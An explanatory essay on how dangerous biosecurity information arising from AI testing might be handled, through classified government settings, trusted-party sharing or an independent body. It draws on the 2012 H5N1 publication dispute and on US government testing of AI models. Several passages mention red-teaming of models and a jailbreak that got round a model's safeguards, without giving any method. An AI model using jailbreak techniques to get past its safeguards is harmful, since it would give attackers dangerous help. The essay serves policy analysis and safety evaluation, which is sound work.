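# Where dangerous biosecurity information about AI should be handled: classified government settings, trusted-party sharing or an independent body

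## Dangerous biological information and three places to handle it

Governments, AI companies and outside researchers test whether AI systems could help someone make a biological weapon. To do this, they have to write down what dangerous help would look like, ask the model for it and keep the answers, and an attacker could use those records too. Biologists faced the same problem long before AI companies did, mostly over whether to publish experiments on pathogens, and much of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from them.

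An information hazard is true information whose spread could cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition comes from *Information Hazards* (2011), an essay by the philosopher Bostrom. *Types of information hazards*, a summary of his scheme on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes data hazards, idea hazards and attention hazards. A data hazard is specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard is a general idea that creates risk even without the details. An attention hazard arises when pointing at something already public makes misuse more likely. A company that keeps all its test data secret can therefore still create an attention hazard by announcing that its model failed the test.

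Most of this knowledge is also dual use, meaning the same finding can help both a vaccine developer and a weapon maker. US policy has a narrower category, dual-use research of concern, for life-sciences work that someone could misapply with little or no modification to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2019) argues that no clear line separates safe information from hazardous information. The danger of a fact depends partly on who reads it. A state weapons programme probably already knows a fact that is easy to rediscover, so publishing it adds little risk if states are the only plausible attackers. But if the plausible attackers are numerous and unskilled, many of them may never work out the same fact on their own.

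AI risk work produces five main kinds of sensitive material. The first is the threat model, which describes who might attack, by what route, and which steps an AI system could make easier. The second is the questions and correct answers used in dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could give material help towards serious harm. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, by Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, lists the usual forms of test: multiple-choice questions; "red-teaming", in which people or other AI models try to draw out harmful capabilities; and trials in which some participants attempt a task with the AI system and others without it. These trials measure uplift, the extra success a person has with the system compared with other resources alone. The third kind is the model outputs from all these tests, which may contain the dangerous help itself.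 The fourth is companies' records of misuse, which show what users tried and how far they got. The fifth is information about weaknesses in safeguards, such as ways past a model's refusals, which both companies and testers discover.

### What openness costs and what secrecy costs

Publication cannot be undone, and public warnings have clearly given an enemy the idea at least once. *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions* (Bakerlee and Alexanian, 2024), a guide for people new to the field, cites a 1999 email in which Ayman al-Zawahiri of al-Qaeda wrote that the group took up biological weapons only after its enemies kept saying how simple they were to make. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) reports that the group then worked from open scientific literature and set up a rudimentary laboratory. It never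 managed the large-scale release it had planned. The case is therefore better evidence that warnings can draw attention to a threat, known as an attention hazard, than that published papers are enough to build a weapon.

Secrecy can also cause harm, though the harm is harder to notice. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently did not neutralise, and they withheld its genetic sequence to avoid helping a poisoner. Few other groups could then work on the toxin, which delayed the discovery that the report was mistaken. When laboratories elsewhere eventually received samples of the bacterium, their results contradicted the original finding on both the sequence and the antitoxins, according to Lewis and colleagues.

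Specialists disagree about which failure is more common. *Anonymous answers*, a set of interviews with eleven biosecurity experts by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, includes one who thinks that merely knowing some harm is possible can be the most dangerous part, as it was with the atomic bomb in the early 1940s. Another thinks almost the reverse, that lurid stories inspire attackers while a frank account of the cost, the delays and the likelihood of arrest would put them off. A third complained that colleagues would not state the problem they had hired people to solve. These opinions come from a small, hand-picked group, but they show that "be careful" is too vague to serve as a policy. Developers designing safeguards, reviewers checking the tests and officials writing rules all need some of the material that an attacker would want.

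### Closed government settings

One option is to do the work within government, including intelligence agencies, using facilities, networks and staff cleared to handle classified information. The best argument for this is that governments already have guarded buildings, vetting and criminal penalties, and they alone have secret intelligence about what adversaries are trying to do. At a US workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), Héctor García Martín of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory suggested running risky experiments under strict controls in government facilities, so that scientists could check a computer's predictions without making the results public. A US national security memorandum of October 2024 had already directed the Department of Defense to advance classified evaluations of advanced AI models for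 biological threats.

Classification is the state's formal decision to restrict information because its release would damage national security. In the United States, presidents have mostly set the rules by executive order. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*, such orders typically specify who may classify information, at what levels, who may have access, and when the secrecy ends. Under President Obama's Executive Order 13526, officials mark information Confidential if its release could damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave.

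A clearance is the government's finding, after a background check, that a person is eligible to see material up to a given level. According to The IT Law Wiki's summary of the order, a person who wants to read a document at that level must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a "need to know", meaning that their job requires that particular document. Whoever holds the document must confirm all this before sharing it. An AI company's head of biosecurity therefore cannot read a classified threat model without a clearance, even if it is about the company's own product.

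A government official interviewed by 80,000 Hours explained that a contractor who discovers a new vulnerability during government work must follow a classification guide, and the discovery may be secret as soon as it is made, even before anyone writes it down. Academics outside that system may stumble on something dangerous and have no safe way to report it to people who could act.

### Trusted-party sharing and an independent body

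Trusted-party sharing limits disclosure to vetted recipients who sign an agreement, without state classification. The case for it is that most of the people who can fix a model work at companies. EBRC's *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025), which covers AI tools for designing proteins and other biological parts, argues that developers cannot set sensible access controls until security experts tell them which threats to guard against. Developers also have to share information themselves. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists sharing developers' information and tools with governments and civil society as one of the available safeguards, so that others can build defences.

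The weak point of trusted-party sharing is deciding whom to trust. Bakerlee and Alexanian discourage even small, careful groups from brainstorming threats because vetting people is hard. They cite Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who spied for Moscow, and, as an alleged case, Bruce Ivins, the US Army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters. Both men had passed government vetting, so the examples are at least as strong an argument against closed government settings.

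The remaining proposal is an independent body, an organisation outside government and industry control that holds sensitive information or decides who may see it. It appeals because companies and governments have mixed motives. A company that tests its own model also wants to sell it. Governments keep quiet for reasons unrelated to hazard. One expert in the 80,000 Hours interviews noted that states usually avoid accusing each other of running weapons programmes because they want to keep working together. Outside testing also depends on developers' goodwill at present. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes access that varies from one developer to the next, with companies often defining the scope of the tests themselves. An independent body could apply one standard to all developers and serve scientists in countries that would never share a classified network. But it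 would start with no power to compel anyone to hand over information, and someone would have to fund it and vet its staff.

### RAND's procedure for deciding what to publish

Whichever place holds the material, someone has to decide whether each finding can be shared outside it. RAND, the American policy research organisation, has set out one of the more concrete procedures for this. Atanda and colleagues wrote it for RAND's Meselson Center, which studies biological threats, and released it in October 2025 as a working paper without peer review. It covers only information, not laboratory materials. They wanted it to be broader than the official US policies so that it could cover subjects such as AI in biology.

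The process begins before a project has funding. The lead researcher submits a short form with the proposal, stating whether the work is likely to uncover a new kind of information hazard, create a new instance of a known one or make an existing one worse. If the answer is "no", the researcher can finish the form in minutes. If it is "yes" or "maybe", the researcher describes the information, who might exploit it, what harm could result and how severe it could be, then proposes precautions and a plan for release. The researcher also sets out the benefits, including any unrelated to defence that would be lost if the work stayed secret. The organisation's leadership then approves the project, asks for changes or stops it.

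Teams with approved projects fill in a longer form of 16 questions within eight weeks of the start, and never later than the midpoint, because some hazards become apparent only once work is under way. At the end of the project, before publication, the team fills in both forms again and the leadership compares the new answers with the old.

Researchers score the longer form in five steps. They rate four questions about likelihood from 1 (almost no chance) to 5 (almost certain), on a scale adapted from the one US intelligence analysts use, and four questions about consequences from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). They average each set, then convert each average into an "anchored" score, which they plot on a five-by-five grid. The position on the grid determines the risk group, which determines the recommendation.

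| Risk group | The research | The results |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Goes ahead | No restriction |
| Intermediate | Goes ahead | Publish without hazardous parts such as methods or sensitive datasets |
| High | Goes ahead | No public release; share with selected people who need to know |
| Critical | Does not go ahead | None |

In the paper's example, a study with a likelihood of 3 and a consequence of 2 falls into the intermediate group. For an AI evaluation, that might mean publishing the score but withholding the questions.

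As Atanda and colleagues concede, the grid is weakest for very unlikely, very harmful events, which cause the most concern in AI and biology. Chances of 0.01% and 1% can fall in the same box even though the expected harm differs a hundredfold, so they advise calculating the risk of such events directly instead of relying on the box's colour. Outside review is also limited. For hard cases the leadership may convene an "independent review entity", but it includes insiders as well as external experts, and it only advises the Center, which makes the decision.

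### A worked example of early disclosure

Scores of this kind don't establish how much a disclosure must help defenders for its benefits to outweigh its risks. Bakerlee and Alexanian illustrate this trade-off with a deliberately artificial example. Suppose that one unpublished weapon design accounts for 5% of all the risk of a biological catastrophe over the next 30 years. If nobody mentions it, others will rediscover it, and it will become common knowledge in year 10.

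Staying silent leaves the world exposed to the design for 20 of the 30 years. The design then accounts for 5% of the total 30-year risk, R, so each exposed year contributes 0.25% of R. Publishing today increases the exposure to 30 years and the design's contribution to 7.5% of R. Bakerlee and Alexanian describe the increase as 2.5 percentage points of total risk, but on their own assumptions it is 2.5% of the total. If R were a 10% chance of catastrophe, publication would raise it to 10.25%, not to 12.5%.

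The calculation so far assumes that disclosure brings no benefit. The table instead assumes that disclosure prompts defences that cut the yearly risk from this design by some fraction, that they work in every exposed year, and that they would never exist under silence. It gives the design's risk as a share of R, which is 5% under silence.

| Cut in yearly risk from defences | Published today | Shared only with defenders, no leak |
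|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5% | 5% |
| One fifth | 6% | 4% |
| One third | 5% | 3.3% |
| One half | 3.75% | 2.5% |

Publication breaks even with silence when defences remove a third of the risk. Confidential sharing does better than publication in every row because defenders can prepare during the ten years of secrecy. If defences cut the risk by a fifth, it would be 6% with a leak on the first day and 4% with no leak, so sharing beats silence as long as the chance of that leak is below one half. If defences cut the risk by only a tenth, the chance of a leak must be below about 22%.

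The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If defenders would build the same protection anyway once the design surfaced in year 10, publishing early is never better. If that protection immediately halved the risk, the total risk would be 2.5% with silence and 3.75% with publication. Other assumptions make publication look better. Lewis and colleagues note that information can grow more hazardous as techniques become cheaper, and if each of the first ten years carried only half the risk of a later one, publication would break even if it cut risk by one fifth. Early rediscovery also favours publication, because publishing a design that would have surfaced in year 2 adds only two years of exposure.

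The main dispute is over how large the defensive benefit tends to be. Bakerlee and Alexanian expect it to be small, because a biological weakness is usually far harder to patch than a software flaw, and the best responses, such as cleaner indoor air and adaptable vaccines, are worth pursuing whatever the specific threat. An expert in the 80,000 Hours interviews who had worked on the synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox, argued instead that governments were not paying attention and that only publicity would make them act. If publicity does produce broad defences, they would need to cut *all* biological risk by only about 2.4% to offset the harm of publishing this one design.

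### Four questions for any arrangement

Jennifer Gibson of Dryad, a research data repository, told the National Academies workshop that a system of graded access would be relatively easy to build technically, but that deciding who should be responsible for it was harder. The number of people with a veto also matters. James Diggans of the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience described how, during the review of a paper on gaps in DNA-order screening, the authors kept removing information until every reviewer was satisfied, which gave the most cautious reviewer outsized influence. EvolutionaryScale, a company that builds protein models, told its reviewers to focus on concrete, immediate risks, and they reached agreement fairly easily.

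The arrangement can exclude people who work on defense. According to one of the 80,000 Hours experts, companies that screen DNA orders can ask the US government which sequences it considers dangerous, but the government tells them only some. Foreign staff may face a further barrier because US export law can treat a technical conversation with them as an export.

At the workshop, Jim Brase of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory described the difficulty of preventing leaks: "Once anybody gets access to it, it's out of your control." A member of RAND's expert panel said much the same about giving information to the government, even on a need-to-know basis. Limiting how many people ever hold the dangerous part therefore protects against leaks better than a promise of confidentiality.

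One expert in the 80,000 Hours interviews suspected severe mistakes in the field's threat models but could not say what they were, because the people who held the models would not show them. Access alone does not ensure that problems are fixed. SecureBio points out that outside evaluators may find a dangerous capability in a company's model, but no rule requires anyone to make sure the company acts on it.

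## The 2012 bird flu papers and the failed attempt at restricted sharing

In the winter of 2011–12, the US government tried to set up trusted-party sharing for two papers on how H5N1 bird flu could spread between mammals. The attempt collapsed in about a hundred days. One paper came from Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and the other from Ron Fouchier's group at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam. H5N1 seldom infects people, but about 60% of those known to have caught it by then had died.

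The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) helped pay for both studies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, NIH did not know the results were dual use until the scientists sent their manuscripts to journals. Kawaoka chose *Nature*, a British journal, and Fouchier chose *Science*, an American one, so both manuscripts had to be sent abroad.

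### A promise of secure access

In autumn 2011 US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts, to review both manuscripts. The board could only advise, and the health department it reported to had no power over journals. It unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board had never recommended this before, and in 2005 it had approved open publication of papers on the reconstruction of the 1918 flu virus.

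The health department accepted the advice. In a statement of 20 December 2011, reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), it promised people with a legitimate need secure access to the missing details. NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) records that the journals' editors would consider removing details from the papers only if flu researchers and surveillance laboratories around the world could still get the full versions. In January leading flu scientists paused related experiments for 60 days, and both journals held the papers back while officials looked for a way to provide that access.

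The World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva on 16–17 February 2012, including representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. They read the full and shortened versions of both papers under tight security, then discussed who would qualify for access, which organisation would govern it, how the details would be sent and whether they would stay confidential.

The group found no workable answers. In its report, also reprinted by the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, it called the problem of reaching scattered laboratories while keeping the material confidential insurmountable. Differences between national laws would make it even harder to set up a scheme quickly. The participants also doubted that redaction would protect much, because the methods were familiar and a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing. They concluded that redaction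 was "not viable" for these two papers because public health workers urgently needed the results, though they thought the world might need a mechanism for restricted sharing later.

In Geneva, Paul Keim, who chaired the US board, and Anthony Fauci, who ran NIH's infectious disease institute, did not support full publication, as CIDRAP News reported in *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication*.

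Secrecy also created a diplomatic problem. Under a 2011 WHO agreement, countries that supply flu virus samples are supposed to share in the benefits of the research. The Congressional Research Service warned that some of these countries might see restricted results as a breach of the agreement and send fewer samples, which would weaken the surveillance that the research was meant to help.

### The board reverses itself

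The board met again in closed session on 29 and 30 March. Its members read revised manuscripts, questioned the scientists and heard a classified security briefing. They also asked about progress on the secure channel. According to NSABB's later account, officials replied that they had not yet identified one but were still looking. But Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist on the board, said in WRVO's public radio report *Bird Flu Studies Mired In Export Control Law Limbo* (2012) that officials told members that sharing with some people and not others "wouldn't be possible". Another member, Ken Berns, said in *One Study, Two Paths* (2012) that there was no good international way to pass on the details and that "no agency was willing to take it on". By all three accounts, the board had no restricted-sharing scheme to approve.

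The board voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 in favour of publishing Fouchier's. The majority asked for scientific clarifications first and warned against adding any detail that would make the paper more useful to an attacker.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. The 12 thought that the revised paper would not immediately help someone planning harm, that the data could improve surveillance and vaccine planning, and that other countries would cooperate less if the United States seemed to be hoarding health information. The six thought Fouchier's data were "immediately and directly enabling". They also doubted the benefits, because they thought surveillance systems were too weak to catch a dangerous strain in real time and that looking for the changes seen in the laboratory might distract people from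 different ones arising in nature.

Michael Osterholm, a flu expert at the University of Minnesota and one of the dissenters, also attacked the process. In a letter quoted by CTV News, he called the evidence at the meeting "one-sided", because members heard how valuable the data were for surveillance but not how poor existing surveillance was. Scientific American's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* reports his argument that dropping the restricted-access option had only "kicked the can down the road", since Fouchier already had a further result that could raise the same question. CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012) reports that NIH rejected the charge of bias, with its official Amy Patterson replying that Osterholm had misunderstood some facts and had not commented on the draft agenda when he had the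 chance.

It is unclear how much the lack of a channel for restricted sharing contributed to the board's reversal. The board gave scientific and public health reasons, and the Congressional Research Service notes that it never ranked them. Berns and Imperiale both said that the lack of a channel also mattered. The 12-to-6 vote is weak evidence that experts prefer open publication to restricted sharing, because nobody offered the board that choice. Both the majority and the minority said there was a critical need for a controlled-access mechanism.

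*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on 2 May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. Both papers had been revised but still included the methods and data that the board had first wanted removed.

### What export and information law did

Export control played a documented part in the failure. US rules normally exempt fundamental research, whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, but researchers lose the exemption once they agree to limit who sees the results. Kawaoka and Fouchier had reluctantly agreed to limited distribution for the sake of security, and that agreement brought their manuscripts under export law.

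From then on, sharing the details abroad could require a licence, and so could a "deemed export", such as discussing them with a foreign colleague inside the United States. Many of the people who most needed the flu data worked in other countries. Two export lawyers, Kimberly Strosnider and Doron Hindin, told the committee behind the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) that researchers can take unclassified, otherwise unrestricted results outside the main US dual-use export rules by releasing them to the public, however sensitive the results are. A scientist might therefore need a licence to send a paper to a colleague overseas but not to publish it online.

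The law still allowed some sharing. For the March meeting, organisers obtained licences from the US and Dutch governments so that foreign experts could read paper copies of the new drafts, which they had to hand back. The WHO group had read the full papers under guard a month earlier. These arrangements worked for a few dozen supervised readers, but nobody managed to set up a standing system for laboratories across the world.

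There is much less evidence that freedom-of-information law contributed to the failure. The US Freedom of Information Act lets people request records from federal agencies, so an agency that ran the channel might have faced requests for the full manuscripts. But the board named neither this Act nor export control in its March findings or its November draft report. In March it wrote only that a mechanism raised complex questions, "many of them legal issues". The NIH statement of December 2011 does not mention the Act either. The Act does appear, alongside classification and export rules, on a National Academies list of existing controls for a later workshop to review. That makes it a plausible concern, but not an established cause of the failure.

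A 1985 presidential directive, NSDD-189, says that the government should restrict fundamental research only by classifying it. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* calls classification impractical in this case because the scientists had already done the work in an unclassified setting. One of the two laboratories was also outside the United States.

### The Dutch licence dispute

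The Dutch government went further and treated sending the manuscript to a foreign journal as an export. It had reason to act before Fouchier formally submitted his revised paper. He told the radio reporter that once he did, *Science* would have a constitutional right under US law to publish it.

Fouchier at first refused to apply for an export licence. "We do not want to create a precedent here," he said in April 2012, according to CIDRAP News' *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. He then applied under protest, and the Dutch government granted the licence the same month. If he had published without one, he might have faced up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015).

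Erasmus challenged the principle in court. Dutch rules, like American ones, exempt basic research and information already in the public domain. Fouchier believed that his work qualified, but a district court ruled on 20 September 2013 that it did not. Newscana's *Don't let fear of bioweapons kill off science* (2013), an opinion piece hostile to the ruling, reports that the judges found that the experiments had a practical aim and that combining public techniques had produced a new result. According to CIDRAP News's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*, the court also held that officials should read the exemptions narrowly and that scientists cannot decide for themselves whether their work is basic research.

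An appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that judgment in 2015. A presentation on the website of the UN disarmament office, UNODA (2021), dates the decision to 22 June, while Arms Control Law gives 15 July. According to both, the court's reason was that Erasmus already had its licence and so had no case to bring. The court therefore left open whether a government may require a licence for a scientific paper, although Dutch officials saw the outcome as support for their approach.

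### How far the precedent applies to AI tests

Everyone involved was trying to build an access system after the dangerous result already existed. US officials had to find a host, a legal basis, a vetting process and a secure way to send the material while two journals waited. The WHO group cited that urgency when it rejected redaction. For the same reason, the board urged funders to look for dual-use problems when scientists first propose a project. A US policy of March 2012 required agencies to review the research they funded. In its first review, NIH examined 785 projects on listed pathogens and toxins and found ten of concern, few enough to plan for individually.

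In November 2012, eight months after its second vote, the board reported that there was still no controlled-access mechanism for such research, so lack of time does not fully explain the failure. With the papers in print, the immediate pressure to create one had gone. *Nature* decided that year never to redact key findings or send them only to selected readers. Its editor, Philip Campbell, later gave the National Academies committee much the same reasons as the Geneva group: nobody had settled who would hold the data or choose the readers, and he doubted that a university could keep the material confidential. A journal did accept such a scheme in 2025, with the Geneva foundation IBBIS controlling access.

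AI companies can keep the questions and model outputs from their internal tests private from the start, whereas academic biologists expect to publish, and other scientists need their methods to check the work. A company probably has no fundamental-research exemption from export rules to lose, though those rules can still affect which foreign colleagues or testers may see the material. NSDD-189 covers federally funded research, so it creates no pressure to publish privately funded tests.

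Dangerous information about AI also often has a smaller audience than the flu research did. Only a few engineers, outside testers and officials may need the full record of a failed AI safeguard, whereas surveillance laboratories on every continent can use a flu warning. The supervised readings of 2012 suggest that sharing with a group that small is manageable. But if a test exposed a weakness that DNA manufacturers everywhere had to fix, the AI company would face most of the problems that made the flu scheme fail.

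Company secrecy also removes a check that worked in 2012. Kawaoka and Fouchier had to send their manuscripts to editors and reviewers, who recognised the danger before publication. The board then published its votes and both sets of reasons, experts from affected countries challenged the American position, and a dissenter's complaint reached the press. A company that finds a comparable hazard in its own model can decide alone what to withhold, and outsiders may never learn that the hazard exists.

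## Confidential government testing of AI models in the United States

US officials also test AI models for dangerous capabilities, mostly in private, so a company may not be the only one that knows about a hazard in its product. Officials received an early warning in 2023, when Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, carried a sealed container into the Eisenhower Executive Office Building, next to the White House. It held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could cause a deadly pandemic if assembled correctly. According to a RAND commentary, Casagrande said an AI chatbot had given him the recipe and offered ideas about the best weather and targets for an attack.

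In a closed meeting, Casagrande could show officials the evidence itself, which he could hardly have done in public. That evidence was limited, because one expert's session with a chatbot is not an uplift trial and owning the ingredients for a virus is far from assembling one. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) described the visit for a wider audience the following year.

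### The nuclear precedent

The best-known classified tests of a commercial AI model concerned nuclear weapons. In 2024 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Department of Energy agency that maintains the American nuclear stockpile. NNSA specialists questioned Claude in a top-secret setting to find out whether it would reveal information useful for building a nuclear weapon.

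In August 2025 Anthropic announced that the partners had also built a classifier, a program that sorts harmless conversations about nuclear subjects from worrying ones. NNSA supplied a list of warning signs at a classification level that the company's staff could see, so the company could act on secret knowledge without holding all of it. Anthropic used the list to write artificial conversations for developing and testing the classifier, and reported 96% accuracy in preliminary tests.

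Biology is a harder case for confidential government testing than nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapon design is secret from the moment anyone produces it, so a company that wrote its own detailed answer key for testing a model on the subject would risk breaking the law. The people who can mark the answers mostly work for the government or its laboratories. Most biological knowledge, however, is in open journals, and many of the people who understand it best work at universities and companies. In biology, the government's exclusive information is mainly intelligence about possible attackers.

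### CAISI and its partners

AI companies that volunteer a model for federal testing deal mainly with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. The department renamed it in 2025 and gave it the lead on *unclassified* evaluations of national security risks, including biological ones. Earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI let NIST examine their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not cover every frontier developer or provide for public transparency about the tests.

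CAISI relies on other agencies for expertise. In November 2024 the Commerce Department announced a testing taskforce with members from the Department of Homeland Security, the National Institutes of Health, the Department of Energy and ten of its national laboratories, and the Department of Defense, including the National Security Agency (NSA). Some of those laboratories have secure computers and biologists with security clearances on the same site.

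Steph Guerra, a biologist now at RAND, built up NIST's capacity to test models for national security risks. In a RAND podcast of October 2026, she divided the biological risks of AI into three kinds: help for people seeking a weapon, help in getting around controls on materials, and the design of weapons that do not exist in nature. Closed government testing is probably most useful for the second kind, because intelligence and police files show how real buyers try to deceive suppliers. For the third, much of the expertise needed to judge a new design is outside government.

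The national security memorandum of October 2024 asked agencies to draw up a roadmap for classified tests of chemical and biological risks from AI, and asked the Department of Energy for a pilot project with suitable facilities. No agency appears to have published a result from such a test, or even a list of the models tested, so outsiders cannot tell whether the programme is large and effective or barely exists.

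Further evidence about CAISI is discouraging. According to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, the centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, UK AISI. The government hired and fired a director within days in April 2026. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July (Stanciuc, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026), and the head of NIST is now also acting director. The centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The centre was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

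### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after calling off an earlier signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmarking process to measure what models can do and to design a voluntary framework for working with developers. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

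A developer that takes part can ask whether its model qualifies and give the government access for up to 30 days. It can also help officials choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who receive the model early. Under the order, the 30-day period comes before release to these partners, so the public may wait longer than the month that news reports often describe. The order creates no licensing requirement, and a developer can decline to take part.

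The classified benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. The order does not mention biology, and its section on testing does not name the Department of Energy, which owns the national laboratories, or the health department. NIST has only a consulting role. The order is therefore better evidence of how the US government runs a closed testing system than of how well it tests for biological risk.

A month may also be too short to test for biological risks. Testers can put prepared questions to a model in days, but an uplift trial can take much longer. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relies on unnamed people briefed on the framework, reports that officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the public versions. This makes the results more realistic but leaves the developer less time to fix whatever the testers find.

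### A framework that remains secret

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time, but declined to describe it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, officials went through the text with invited companies. Fortune (2026) reported that companies without an invitation, and much of the industry, still did not know what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners were.

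Most of what is known about the framework's contents comes from people who spoke to Axios. They said that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. It excludes open models, which developers let others download and run. Officials from several agencies take part in each review. During the review period, the government must store models in high-security environments, limit which employees can use them and keep detailed logs of access. These are sensible precautions against leaks, but nobody outside the government can check whether agencies follow them.

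Neither the government nor a company has to publish the results of a review, or even disclose that one took place. Some companies disclose reviews voluntarily. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that his company had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. He did not say what the testers had found.

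The framework was still unpublished in early November 2026. Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested it in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. The two sides then agreed on a narrower list of documents. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber policy for the White House, said it was withholding every record it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's index, and The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reports the refusal.

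| Records withheld | Pages | Grounds the government gave |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cyber information; privileged internal advice |
| Draft executive order, dated 24 May, with discussion of legal authority | 7 | Privileged internal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

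The national security ground applies only to information that the government has properly classified, but officials implied in August that the framework was unclassified. When reporters asked about it, a White House official answered that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the administration would "broadcast them to everyone". Officials may have classified the document later, or the official may have spoken imprecisely. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons.

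### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, a different part of the government showed that it could stop a release without a voluntary framework. On 12 June, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order applied to every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Its logic resembles that of the deemed-export rule that complicated the bird flu papers.

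Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) says the time allowed was ninety minutes and alleges that the government had never before used this authority to control access to an AI model. Although the directive did not order a general shutdown, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, saying this was the only way to be sure of complying.

Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company believed that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (ypyl, 2026), a summary on a personal website, gives the company's main objection. Anthropic had reviewed a technique that worked only in narrow circumstances and exposed minor, known software flaws, and it argued that other public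 models could do the same. The company warned that almost no developer could release a new model if the government applied that standard to everyone.

EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes a passage in which Anthropic supported letting the government block unsafe models through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

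The government first let a limited group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, without naming them or explaining how it chose them. It then lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. The company's brief notice, which Willison (2026) reproduces, gives no reason for the change.

Outsiders cannot tell from this sequence who was right. Anthropic had a commercial reason to play down the flaw, and the government had shown the public no evidence that it was serious. Eighteen days would have been long enough for the company to repair a dangerous flaw, or for officials to conclude that they had overreacted. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, adds a reason for suspicion: the administration had previously retaliated against AI companies for limiting how customers could use their technology. That does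 not show that the June directive was retaliation, but the government could have answered the charge more easily if an independent reviewer had seen its evidence.

The concern in June was about cyber capabilities. A biological case would be harder to handle openly because publishing a working method for extracting weapons advice from a model would create an information hazard. But the developer needs to know the method to block it, so withholding it from the company would not protect anyone for long. Supporters of a proposed classified fusion center hope it would give companies a regular way to receive such details.

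The episode also makes the framework look less voluntary, because a developer that declines a review now knows that the Commerce Department can intervene at short notice. Protect Democracy alleges that in late June OpenAI privately agreed to limit its most advanced models to partners vetted by the government. Fear of another directive might explain such an agreement, though the complaint contains no direct evidence of the company's motive.

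### What the government can offer

Government testers can design better tests when intelligence helps them decide what to look for. If analysts know that a group has money and a laboratory but keeps failing at one step, testers can concentrate on whether a model helps with that step, while a company working from public sources would have to guess which step to test. The questions in such a test would reveal what the analysts know, which is a good reason to keep them classified even if the biology is in textbooks.

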